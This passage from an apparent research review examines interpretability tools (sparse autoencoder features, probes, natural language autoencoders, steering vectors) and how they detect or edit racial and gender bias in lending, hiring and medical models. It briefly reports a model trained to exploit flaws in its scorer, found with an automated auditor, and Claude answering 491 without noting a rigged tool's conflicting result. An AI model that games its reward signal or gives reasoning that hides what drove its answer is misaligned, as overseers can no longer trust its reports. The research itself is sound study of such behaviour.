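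The forecasts went wrong on Treasury bills, which are short-term US government debt. Chen and colleagues gave the model *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021 and compared its forecasts with surveys of professional forecasters. During the 2008 financial crisis, the model predicted that the Treasury bill rate would rise, while the professionals predicted that it would fall. Given a one-sentence description of the crisis, the model explained that investors would rush to buy Treasury bills and push up the rate. Such buying raises the bills' price and lowers the rate. The model's explanation also left out the likelihood that the central bank would cut rates.

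The researchers then increased the feature most strongly associated with quantitative easing, a policy in which a central bank buys bonds to lower interest rates. They used the same strength for every article and month. The false rise in 2008 disappeared, and the forecasts followed the professionals' revisions closely.

The model was also too optimistic about company news. It classified 67.6% of 2.1 million short Reuters alerts from 2015 to 2024 as positive, although only 48.7% came with a positive return on the stock. Lowering a feature for positive sentiment reduced the share of positive labels to 58.4%. Asking the model to be less optimistic overcorrected badly, and it labelled almost no alerts positive.

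The researchers simulated buying stocks with positive news and betting against those with negative news. Lowering the feature raised the Sharpe ratio, which measures average return relative to its fluctuations, from 4.24 to 4.51. This gain of about 6% may be slightly overstated because they tried six steering strengths on the same returns without choosing one in advance. But the ratio changed smoothly with the strength, which makes a lucky result less likely.

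### Choosing a feature after seeing the error

In the Treasury bill experiment, Chen and colleagues found the error by comparing the model's forecasts with those of professionals, then picked a feature to change to correct it. They did not show that low values of the quantitative easing feature would have warned of the error in 2008, or how often the same warning would have appeared when the forecast was right. Someone who knew how bond prices work could have caught the mistake by reading the model's written explanation, without access to its activations.

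With so many features, it is easy to find an apparent warning sign in hindsight. Suppose each of the 131,072 features were active on a random half of all answers. For any ten answers, a given feature would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being active on all the wrong ones and none of the right ones, so about 128 features would fit this pattern by luck. Some of them might have plausible labels. Real features are inactive most of the time, which changes the numbers, but searching a long list after the fact will still turn up coincidences.

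Researchers can use known errors to choose a feature if they then test it on different answers. For example, a bank could use its model's wrong answers from last year to choose a feature and a threshold, fix both, and count the hits and false alarms on this year's answers. Researchers evaluate probes this way, and a feature with a readable label needs the same test.

### Features for unfamiliar names

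Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues came closer to this standard in an earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), which looked for features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

For each feature, they calculated how often it was active at the last token of known names and of unknown names, and took the difference. A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked features by the lowest of the four scores, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

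The best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men", while the best "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The unknown features were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

Steering showed that these features can affect behaviour. Adding the unknown feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Adding the known feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist. These additions were large, about twice the length of the activation itself. Refusals also dropped sharply when Ferrando and colleagues prevented the model from writing anything in the unknown feature's direction, which is stronger evidence of the feature's effect.

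They then looked for a feature that predicts wrong answers on questions the model did not decline. They used one part of the data to choose the feature whose average value just before the model began to answer differed most reliably between right and wrong answers. It predicted wrong answers on separate test questions with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature is active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

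An AUROC of 0.73 from a single readable feature is a good result, but the questions were about obscure facts, where errors come from missing knowledge. In Wang's tests on company filings, many confident wrong answers had the right figures but faulty arithmetic. There is no obvious reason why a feature for unfamiliar names would detect those errors.

### Features compared with plain probes

A classifier on SAE features and a linear probe on the full activation start from the same vector, so comparing them shows what the features add. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from grammar to whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

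They then tested whether adding SAE features would help a practitioner who already had five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, the practitioner would choose the method that did best on validation data and score it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, SAE features did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered the average test score.

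The researchers expected features to help more in difficult conditions, because a short list of meaningful concepts should be harder to overfit. They tried as few as two training examples, classes as unbalanced as 95 to 5, and training sets with up to half the labels flipped at random. The features had no advantage on average in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, for example in language, ordinary logistic regression did better overall.

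Readable labels helped identify features that looked irrelevant to a task. For example, one of the eight features in a classifier for the phrase "living room" was about materials for scientific experiments. Dropping features whose labels looked irrelevant improved performance on the changed text in two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052 AUROC. A person can't prune an ordinary probe this way, but even with pruning, the features were not better than ordinary probes overall.

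Results on questions a model cannot answer from the supplied text are more mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found that the best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on the kind of question used for training, compared with 0.9 for a linear probe. On other datasets, a few features matched the probe, and some did better than the probe on one dataset where it did badly. But the paper identifies these features by how well they do on the new data, and describes finding them in advance as an open problem.

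*HalluSAE* (2026) reports the most favourable result, with features detecting hallucinations better than full activations do and holding up better on new kinds of data. It ranks features by how much they contribute to hallucinated output and highlights four from the top 50 that are easy to interpret, including one for shifted numbers and one for confused entities. A bank would want the feature for shifted numbers. However, because the four were chosen for being easy to interpret, the other 46 may be much less readable.

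Part of the problem may be that the signal is spread over many features. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) selected features by how much information each gives about whether the retrieved text supports an answer. Detection still got worse as the number of features fell, though much more slowly than with randomly chosen features. A detector that needs hundreds of features is hard to read, even if each feature has a label. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested linear probes, random forests and SAE features, and found that overall the detectors failed to generalize to data unlike their training data.

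Chen and colleagues found that features were clearly better than full activations for predicting stock returns from news. A logistic regression on their 7,278 economic features gave a Sharpe ratio of 5.22, while the same method on the full activations gave 3.67. However, the features came from layer 20 of 42 and the activations from the last layer, which is often a worse place for a probe. Some of the difference could therefore come from the layer, and a fair test would take both from layer 20.

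These comparisons support using features to investigate what a probe has learned, and using the plain probe as the detector until features perform better on the firm's own labelled answers.

### Turning an activation into text

An SAE can describe an activation only with the features it has learned, and even a good feature has only a short label. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of features with ordinary text. They work at Anthropic and tested the method on the company's Claude models, but also released versions for open models.

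A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives an activation $h$ in place of one token's vector and writes a description $z$ of a few hundred tokens. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's earlier layers, reads only the description and produces a vector $\hat{h}$. Training adjusts both to reduce the error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. It uses ordinary regression for the reconstructor and reinforcement learning for the verbalizer, sampling several descriptions of the same activation and making those that lead to smaller errors more likely.

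The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

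The descriptions can mention a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it, even if nobody asked about either. Reading them could be more practical for a bias audit than searching for a feature. An auditor could run the method on loan applications and search the descriptions for references to race or gender. Finding one would be a reason to test matched pairs of applications, because a model can represent an applicant's gender without using it in the decision.

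The method can also help explain an unfaithful answer. In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate method that traces the influence of SAE features supported this explanation.

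Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on their ordinary meaning rather than a hidden code. The descriptions also agreed well with SAE features, though the features are usually less specific.

Another check used steering. While Claude was writing a couplet about a carrot, the description of one activation mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model went on to use. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the old and new descriptions into vectors. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the activation could make the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house", but this worked cleanly only about half the time.

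However, the descriptions contain many false details, and further training did not reduce them. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. In finance, a description that mentions falling revenue therefore deserves more trust than one that gives the figure.

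A reader can check the verbalizer's claims about the prompt against the prompt, but can't check its claims about what the model has inferred that way. The verbalizer is a full language model and might make its own inferences. If an application said that the applicant was a nurse, the verbalizer could add "female" because of its own stereotype, even if the activation contained nothing about gender. Linear probes and SAEs are less able to add information because they apply only simple operations to the activation.

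In the method's best practical result, researchers gave an automated auditor a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. With a natural language autoencoder, the auditor could find the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, while an SAE trained on general text did not reliably help. The same concern applies here. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than the activations.

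The method takes about 500 tokens of output to describe each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. For a long company filing, an analyst would need to choose which tokens to examine, perhaps using a probe that takes less compute.

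## Race in mortgage decisions: equal outputs, different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, conclude from their mortgage experiments that equal outputs can hide a racial bias that might return under other conditions. As evidence, they flipped decisions by adding back the difference between the two groups' activations. The strength of this evidence depends largely on how much they had to enlarge the difference.

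### Equal approval rates

The researchers generated 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score band, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one applicant had one of 15 Black-associated names and the other had one of 15 White-associated names. The main model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer open model from Google, which could answer only "A" for approve or "B" for deny. The decision margin, which is the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B", shows how close each decision was.

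Gemma approved 27.27% of the applicants with White-associated names (409 of 1,500) and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names (407 of 1,500). The two decisions differed in only 22 pairs. Gemma approved only the applicant with the White-associated name in 12 of these pairs, and only the applicant with the Black-associated name in the other 10. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 83% of the time (p = 0.83). Because so few decisions differed, a true gap of more than about 0.8 percentage points is unlikely. The average margins were also nearly equal. Approvals rose with credit scores, so the decisions did depend on the contents of the applications.

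Other mortgage experiments have found gaps. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) asked five open models what interest rate to offer 197 simulated applicants, and changed only the applicant's race. When a full application stated the race, the rates were on average 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher for Black applicants. When the application instead named a university, the historically Black Howard or the mostly White Brigham Young, the gap was 1 to 16 basis points. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* gives the abstract of another experiment, in which models from three leading firms recommended more denials and higher rates for Black applicants. Telling those models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals.

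These results are compatible with the equal approvals in Gemma. Cook and Kazinnik used older models, and an interest rate can rise by a few basis points even when a yes-or-no decision would stay the same. A stated race is also a stronger cue than a name, and the two universities differ in religion as well as race. But the results show that equal treatment in one mortgage test is weak evidence of equal treatment with other models, questions or cues.

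### The difference vector

For each pair $i$, Tripathy and Buckmann recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. They subtracted the activation for the White-associated name from the one for the Black-associated name and averaged the results over all $N$ pairs. This gives one difference vector for each layer $l$:

$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h^l_{i,B} - h^l_{i,W} \right)$$

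They measured it in three ways. The simplest is its length, $\lVert \mu^l \rVert$. The normalised distance divides this length by the typical length of the activations themselves:

$$\rho^l = \frac{\lVert \mu^l \rVert}{\frac{1}{2}\left( \lVert \bar h^l_B \rVert + \lVert \bar h^l_W \rVert \right)}$$

where $\bar h^l_B$ and $\bar h^l_W$ are the average activations for the two groups. The last measure is the cosine similarity between the two activations in a pair, averaged over all pairs.

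In Gemma, the length grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, while the cosine similarity stayed close to 1. This is possible because the activations also grew. The example below uses one pair, with two numbers in each activation. The late-layer figures match the sizes reported for Gemma, and the middle-layer figures are invented.

| | Middle layer | Late layer |
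|---|---|---|
| Activation, White-associated name | (10,000, 0) | (120,000, 0) |
| Activation, Black-associated name | (10,000, 100) | (120,000, 1,200) |
| Difference vector | (0, 100) | (0, 1,200) |
| Length of the difference | 100 | 1,200 |
| Normalised distance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |

The difference between the two activations is 12 times as long in the late layer, but it is the same share of the activations' length, and the angle between them hasn't changed.

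Something similar probably happened in Gemma. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the growing length of the difference as the model amplifying a demographic signal, but they also report that the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46. Most of the growth between these layers could therefore be growth of the whole residual stream. Such growth is common, and *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that the stream's length increased by a factor of 1.5 to 4.4 across the layers studied in three other models. The growth also has little effect on later computation, because each layer rescales its input before using it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the direction of an activation then matters far more than its length.

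The increase before layer 24 is more informative because it shows that the model carries some information about the name to the final token, where it makes the decision. Both prompts in a pair end with the same token, so the difference at that token starts at zero and grows only when attention heads bring in information from earlier in the prompt.

In the final layer, the length drops from about 1,200 to about 8. The researchers describe this as a fail-safe that suppresses racial differences just before the output. But the software library they used normally returns the last layer's vector after the model's final rescaling step, and that step alone could cause most of the drop. The normalised distance would be a better test, since it falls only if the difference shrinks relative to the rest of the activation.

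The researchers also looked for the difference in sparse autoencoder features at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. They used regression to rank the features by how much their values varied with race after accounting for the financial details. None of the top features was identifiably connected with race. The researchers suggest that race might be spread over many features, or that autoencoders with about 16,000 features might be too small to isolate it. A difference of 1% might also be lost in the reconstruction error.

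### Steering the decisions

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added it back to the activations while the model ran:

$$\tilde h^l = h^l + d\,\alpha\,\mu^l$$

Here $d$ is +1 to push an activation towards the average for Black-associated names and −1 to push it towards the average for White-associated names. The experiments covered strengths $\alpha$ from 5 to 40 at every second layer and measured the flip rate, the share of decisions that change.

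They ran this test on 100 of the matched pairs, dividing the applications by name and original decision.

| Name | Original decision | Applications | Pushed towards | Change counted as a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated | approved | 32 | Black-associated average | approval to denial |
| Black-associated | approved | 31 | White-associated average | approval to denial |
| White-associated | denied | 68 | Black-associated average | denial to approval |
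| Black-associated | denied | 69 | White-associated average | denial to approval |

Steering at strength 40 in layers 18 to 24 changed nearly all of the 32 approvals for applicants with White-associated names to denials. Steering in early or late layers had little effect. The researchers report much weaker effects in the other three groups and call this asymmetry a directional bias that output tests can't detect.

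Some of the asymmetry would appear in any model where the vector makes denial more likely and its reverse makes approval more likely. Pushing a denial further towards denial can't change the decision, and neither can pushing an approval further towards approval. Surprisingly, though, pushing towards approval did not reverse the denials of applicants with Black-associated names.

This could mean that the model responds differently to the two directions, or that the denials were farther from the threshold than the approvals. For example, if the vector lowers the margin by 2 and its reverse raises it by 2, an approval with a margin of 1.5 would flip, but a denial with a margin of −4 would not. Because Gemma denied almost three-quarters of applicants, many of the denials may have been far from the threshold. Comparing changes in the margin instead of flip rates would separate these explanations.

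Qwen2.5-14B also approved both groups at similar rates, but the asymmetry was reversed. Steering worked best on applicants with Black-associated names, and its effect peaked in later layers than in Gemma. A bank therefore couldn't assume that a result from one model applies to another.

Llama-3.1-8B also had equal outputs and a growing difference vector, but steering did not reliably flip its decisions. In the layers where steering had an effect, the probabilities of "A" and "B" added up to less than 0.5, so without the forced choice the model would more likely have written something else. The researchers attribute this incoherence to the model's smaller size and don't treat it as evidence that Llama resists steering. The result also shows that a forced choice between two letters can return a decision even when the model is no longer functioning normally.

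### How large the changes were

A steering strength of 40 means adding 40 times the average difference between the two groups. That difference is about 1% of the activation's length, so the addition is about 40% of it. In the middle-layer example, steering changes (10,000, 0) to (10,000, 4,000), while the natural activation for a Black-associated name is (10,000, 100). Changing the name rotates the activation by about 0.6 degrees, and steering rotates it by about 22 degrees.

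Even the weakest steering was five times the natural difference. The original comparison comes closest to a test at strength 1. Swapping the names changed the decision in 22 of 1,500 pairs, and the changes did not clearly favour either group.

The small number of approved applications is less of a problem. If all 32 flipped, the 95% interval for the true flip rate would start at about 89%, so chance alone can't explain the result. Neighbouring layers gave similar results, so it is also unlikely that the researchers chose a layer that worked only by chance. But the applications share one prompt format and a short list of names, so the exact flip rates may not hold for other prompts or names.

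Unequal lengths make another of the experiments hard to interpret. Because steering in late layers did little, Tripathy and Buckmann wanted to know whether the long difference vectors there were only noise. They took the vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and added them at layer 24, where steering was effective. They divided the resulting flip rate by the flip rate of layer 24's own vector:

$$\mathcal{E}^{S,\alpha} = \frac{\mathcal{F}_S^{24,\alpha}}{\mathcal{F}^{24,\alpha}}$$

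where $S$ is the layer that supplied the vector. The vector from layer 46 flipped every approval at a strength of only 10, and the ratio was above 1 for layers 44 and 46. The researchers conclude that the late vectors contain an amplified signal that can still affect decisions.

But they report no adjustment for length. In the two-number example, layer 24's own vector at strength 40 adds 4,000 to an activation of length 10,000. The late vector at strength 10 adds 12,000, three times as much at a quarter of the strength. We would expect a ratio above 1 even if the two vectors pointed in the same direction and differed only in length. The experiment does suggest that the late vectors are not pure noise, provided random vectors of the same length wouldn't have the same effect.

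The placebo test, in which the researchers repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group, has a similar problem. The resulting vectors were much shorter, even relative to the activations, and flipped far fewer approvals. The researchers take this as evidence that differences between individual names can't explain the main result.

Averaging would tend to make the placebo vectors short even if individual names had large effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows that differences pointing in opposite directions cancel. For example, two pairs with the same names in opposite orders might have differences of (0, 300) and (0, −300), which average to zero. In the main experiment, the Black-associated name always comes first in the subtraction, so any consistent difference between the lists remains in the average.

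The placebo therefore supports the claim that Gemma's activations differ systematically between the two lists of names. That difference may include things other than race, such as how common the names are. A stricter placebo would divide the names from one racial group into two fixed lists and always subtract in the same order. The placebo's weaker steering is less informative, because multiplying a shorter vector by 40 changes the activations less. Tripathy and Buckmann don't report rescaling the placebo vectors to the length of the original.

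### A dormant bias or an abnormal input

The researchers interpret the results to mean that Gemma has learned an association between race and creditworthiness, and that its training to follow instructions has suppressed the association's effect on decisions without removing it. If so, the association is a dormant risk that a lender could miss even with a careful matched-pair test. Alternatively, the large vectors may put the model into a state that no application would produce, in which case the flipped decisions show only how it behaves in that state.

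*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how an abnormal state can give a misleading result. In its example, a small network receives four numbers and chooses class A if any of three units is active. One unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the other two, and is active if the total is positive.

| Input | Result for this unit | Class |
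|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 | B |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), after steering | 0.5 | A |

The unit is inactive for all four natural inputs. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to (0, 0, 1, 0) at strength 1, without scaling it up, gives the last row. The decision changes from B to A, as a researcher would hope, but only because steering has activated a unit that none of the natural inputs activate.

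Larger changes make such problems more likely. According to *Why Steering Works* (2026), small shifts can adjust behaviour in a targeted way, but large ones can push activations outside the region the model learned to handle in training. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found a related effect in simple tasks such as counting forward from a day of the week. Steering in a straight line produced unnatural patterns of output, while steering along the curve where natural activations lie gave outputs much closer to normal.

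Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under some practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered activation exactly. Prompts consist of separate tokens, so the activations they can produce are isolated points, and adding a vector almost always moves the activation to somewhere between them. Mishra et al. warn against treating successful steering as evidence of what prompts can do. However, the proof also applies to a tiny vector that barely changes anything, so it doesn't show that steering at strength 40 is misleading.

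*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence against the abnormal-input reading. It introduces a test for whether a steered decision depends on unusual activity in later layers. The test records the range of values each later neuron takes in ordinary runs with the same output, then repeats the steered run while holding every neuron within its range. If the decision margin largely disappears, it depended on values outside the normal range.

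They tried this on grammar and pronoun tasks in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. When they steered with difference vectors at strengths up to 5, at most 0.2% of the successful changes relied heavily on out-of-range activity. This suggests that steering doesn't usually work through abnormal neuron values, at least at moderate strengths. But a strength of 40 is far beyond the range they tested, and the test almost never detects cases where each neuron stays within its own range but the combination of values is unnatural. They also found that a steered activation's distance from natural ones was a poor indicator of misleading successes, so a distance check would not settle the question for Gemma.

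Tripathy and Buckmann also found that changing the prompt or lightly retraining the model could produce racial gaps in approvals that had been equal. This is more direct evidence of a practical risk than the steering results, since a deployed system's prompt can change and its model can be retrained. But it doesn't show that the difference vector carries the bias, because any model that can distinguish names could probably learn to treat them differently, even if it started with no hidden association between race and credit.

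### Experiments that could settle it

The simplest missing control is to steer with other vectors of the same length as the race vector. These could be random vectors, same-race vectors, or vectors for a detail that shouldn't affect creditworthiness, such as the applicant's favourite colour. If they flipped approvals about as often as the race vector, the flips would reflect how strongly the model was steered. Agarwal and colleagues used random vectors this way in their work on sign errors.

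Measuring the margin at strengths of 1, 2 and 3 would show whether the effect exists near its natural size. A small, steady shift in the margin from strength 1 upwards would support the dormant-risk reading, particularly if Liu and Chen's test found no reliance on abnormal activity. If nothing changed until strength 20 or 30 and decisions then shifted suddenly, abnormal input would be the more likely explanation.

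An even better test would start with cases where the outputs already differ. Cook and Kazinnik did something close to this with the interest-rate gaps in their five models. They built a race vector from pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white", and added or subtracted a small multiple of it at each layer. This reduced the average gap by about a third across models and prompts. When a full application stated race, the gap fell from 32.4 to 9.5 basis points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 6.5 to 6.1 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

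These improvements are probably somewhat overstated. For each model and prompt, the researchers chose the best of 21 strengths and which group's applications to alter, apparently using the same applications on which they report the gap. Changing the output with the vector also doesn't show that the vector caused the original difference, and the same is true of the neuron that Park and colleagues used to shift buy and sell decisions.

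To run this test on Gemma, the researchers would use a prompt or retrained version that produces a racial gap in approvals. They would remove the original race difference vector at its natural size, then compare the effect with that of removing other vectors of the same length. If only removing the race vector closed the gap on new applications, the difference they found when outputs were equal would be the source of the later bias. If the gap remained, the model would be producing it some other way, and monitoring that vector would not protect applicants.

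## Demographic signals in hiring and medicine

The mortgage experiments did not test whether removing a race signal at its natural size would close a gap in a model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks ran a similar test in hiring, and the gap almost disappeared. In medicine, researchers have found comparable signals, but removing them has worked less well and isn't always desirable.

### Hiring gaps in realistic prompts

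Karvonen and Marks took 111 real resumes for IT jobs and varied only the details that signal race and gender, such as the name. They asked each model whether to interview the candidate, and every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In simple prompts, the average racial gap in interview rates was 2 percentage points or less in all four open models they tested. When they added a description of the employer from Meta's careers page, the gap grew to as much as 11.6 points. Three closed models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

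On average, the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gap was usually smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's description were causing the gaps, but deleting those passages made little difference.

The models' written explanations didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 resumes when the demographic details changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, a Black woman's resume and a White man's differed only in name and pronoun, yet the model described her military IT skills as transferable and treated his military background as a reason for rejection.

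### Affine editing

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks found a direction for race and another for gender, then set every activation to a neutral position along each. They derived both directions from short synthetic prompts about decisions such as hiring and credit, not from the resumes.

For race, let $r_B$ and $r_W$ be the average activations at one layer for prompts about Black and White people. The direction $u$ is the difference between them, with each number divided by its standard deviation $\sigma$ and the result scaled to length 1:

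$$w = \frac{r_B - r_W}{\sigma}, \qquad u = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Dividing by $\sigma$ stops a few numbers with very large values from dominating. The neutral value $b$ is halfway between the two groups' positions along $u$, and the edit moves each activation $h$ to that value:

$$b = \frac{r_B \cdot u + r_W \cdot u}{2}, \qquad h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose $r_W$ is (3, 4), $r_B$ is (9, 12) and both numbers have the same standard deviation. Then $u$ is (0.6, 0.8), the two averages lie at 5 and 15 along $u$, and $b$ is 10. Now suppose two copies of a resume differ only in the name.

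| | White-associated name | Black-associated name |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (4, 2) | (10, 10) |
| Position along $u$ | 4 | 14 |
| After affine editing | (7.6, 6.8) | (7.6, 6.8) |
| After setting the position to zero | (1.6, −1.2) | (1.6, −1.2) |

Setting the position to zero or to the midpoint makes the copies identical along this direction, but zero lies well outside the range of either group. In early trials, setting it to zero stopped Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers, so Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint. Neither edit would remove differences in other directions.

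The researchers applied the edit at every token and layer. In this example, it moves the activations by 6 and 4, while the natural difference is 10. Tripathy and Buckmann's steering added as much as 40 times the natural difference. The hiring result is therefore less likely to come from activations that no real prompt would produce.

### Smaller gaps, but different decisions

The table shows the average racial gap before and after editing, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean Black candidates were favoured. The second test used a description of General Motors and an instruction to accept only roughly the top 10% of candidates. The third replaced names with membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory).

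| Model | Meta | General Motors, selective | College, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −1.0 |

The edit reduced the gap in all 12 cases. The college results are especially useful because directions from a different dataset also worked on an indirect cue. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, but an edit that removed only information about names would have done little to reduce the gap in the college results.

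Averaging over the four instructions makes the results look more consistent than they were. With one instruction, Gemma-3 12B's gender gap grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points after editing.

The edit reduced general ability only slightly in most models. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B.

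The edit had a larger side effect on how many candidates the models accepted. In the Meta test, Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but even Black candidates, the group the model favoured, had a rate of only 58.6% before the edit. Mistral's overall rate fell to 32.9%, slightly below its original 33.9% rate for White candidates. Closing the gap between two groups shouldn't push the overall rate outside the range of their original rates, so the edit must also have changed something else. Long resumes may lie at a different position along $u$ than the short synthetic prompts for reasons unrelated to race, in which case the edit would shift all of them.

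When told to accept only the best candidates for General Motors, Gemma-3 12B accepted 59% before the edit and 74% after it. This increase matters most when places are limited. An employer would need to check that the edited model still picks the strongest candidates and that it treats groups equally.

### Other cues and other groups

Removing names from resumes is not enough to prevent bias, as the college test shows. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised resumes for Singapore by changing details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. Models could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. The models favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, so the preference for women that Karvonen and Marks found doesn't hold everywhere.

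Editing race and gender also leaves other attributes, such as disability, unchanged. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. Alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, had shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired and those of gender and race towards higher odds.

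### Internal differences without a hiring gap

Karvonen and Marks tested whether sparse autoencoder features could be used to predict bias before it appeared in a model's decisions. Models that relied more on race and gender features in simple prompts seemed to develop larger demographic gaps in realistic ones. But the researchers had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they could not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

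Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, subtracted the average activation for sentences by novices from the average for sentences by experts, and used the position along this difference vector as an expertise score. Stating a user's race, gender or income changed the score, though none of these should affect a judgement of expertise.

Steering along the vector also changed hiring decisions. Gemma-2-2B normally accepted 49.6% of candidates. Steering in one direction raised this to 74.6%, and steering in the other lowered it to 24.8%. Yet without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups.

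These findings are compatible because a large change in the score can alter a decision even if the slight changes that demographics can cause do not. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score is not a simple measure of who gets hired. Fuentes and Mueller reasonably warn that the differences might surface under other prompts, but they did not test this.

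### Where a model represents a patient's gender and race

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to look for the same kinds of information in a medical setting. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease. In its descriptions, 94% of patients with multiple sclerosis were female, compared with about 76% of real patients in the US.

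The researchers took the feed-forward activation for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted it at the name of the disease. The insertion had the strongest effect at layer 18. At its natural size, the activation didn't reliably change the patient's gender, but doubling it made the model describe every patient with multiple sclerosis as male. An activation from the word "prostate" had the same effect when enlarged. It also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about jobs such as nursing, so the model apparently uses similar representations of gender in and outside medicine.

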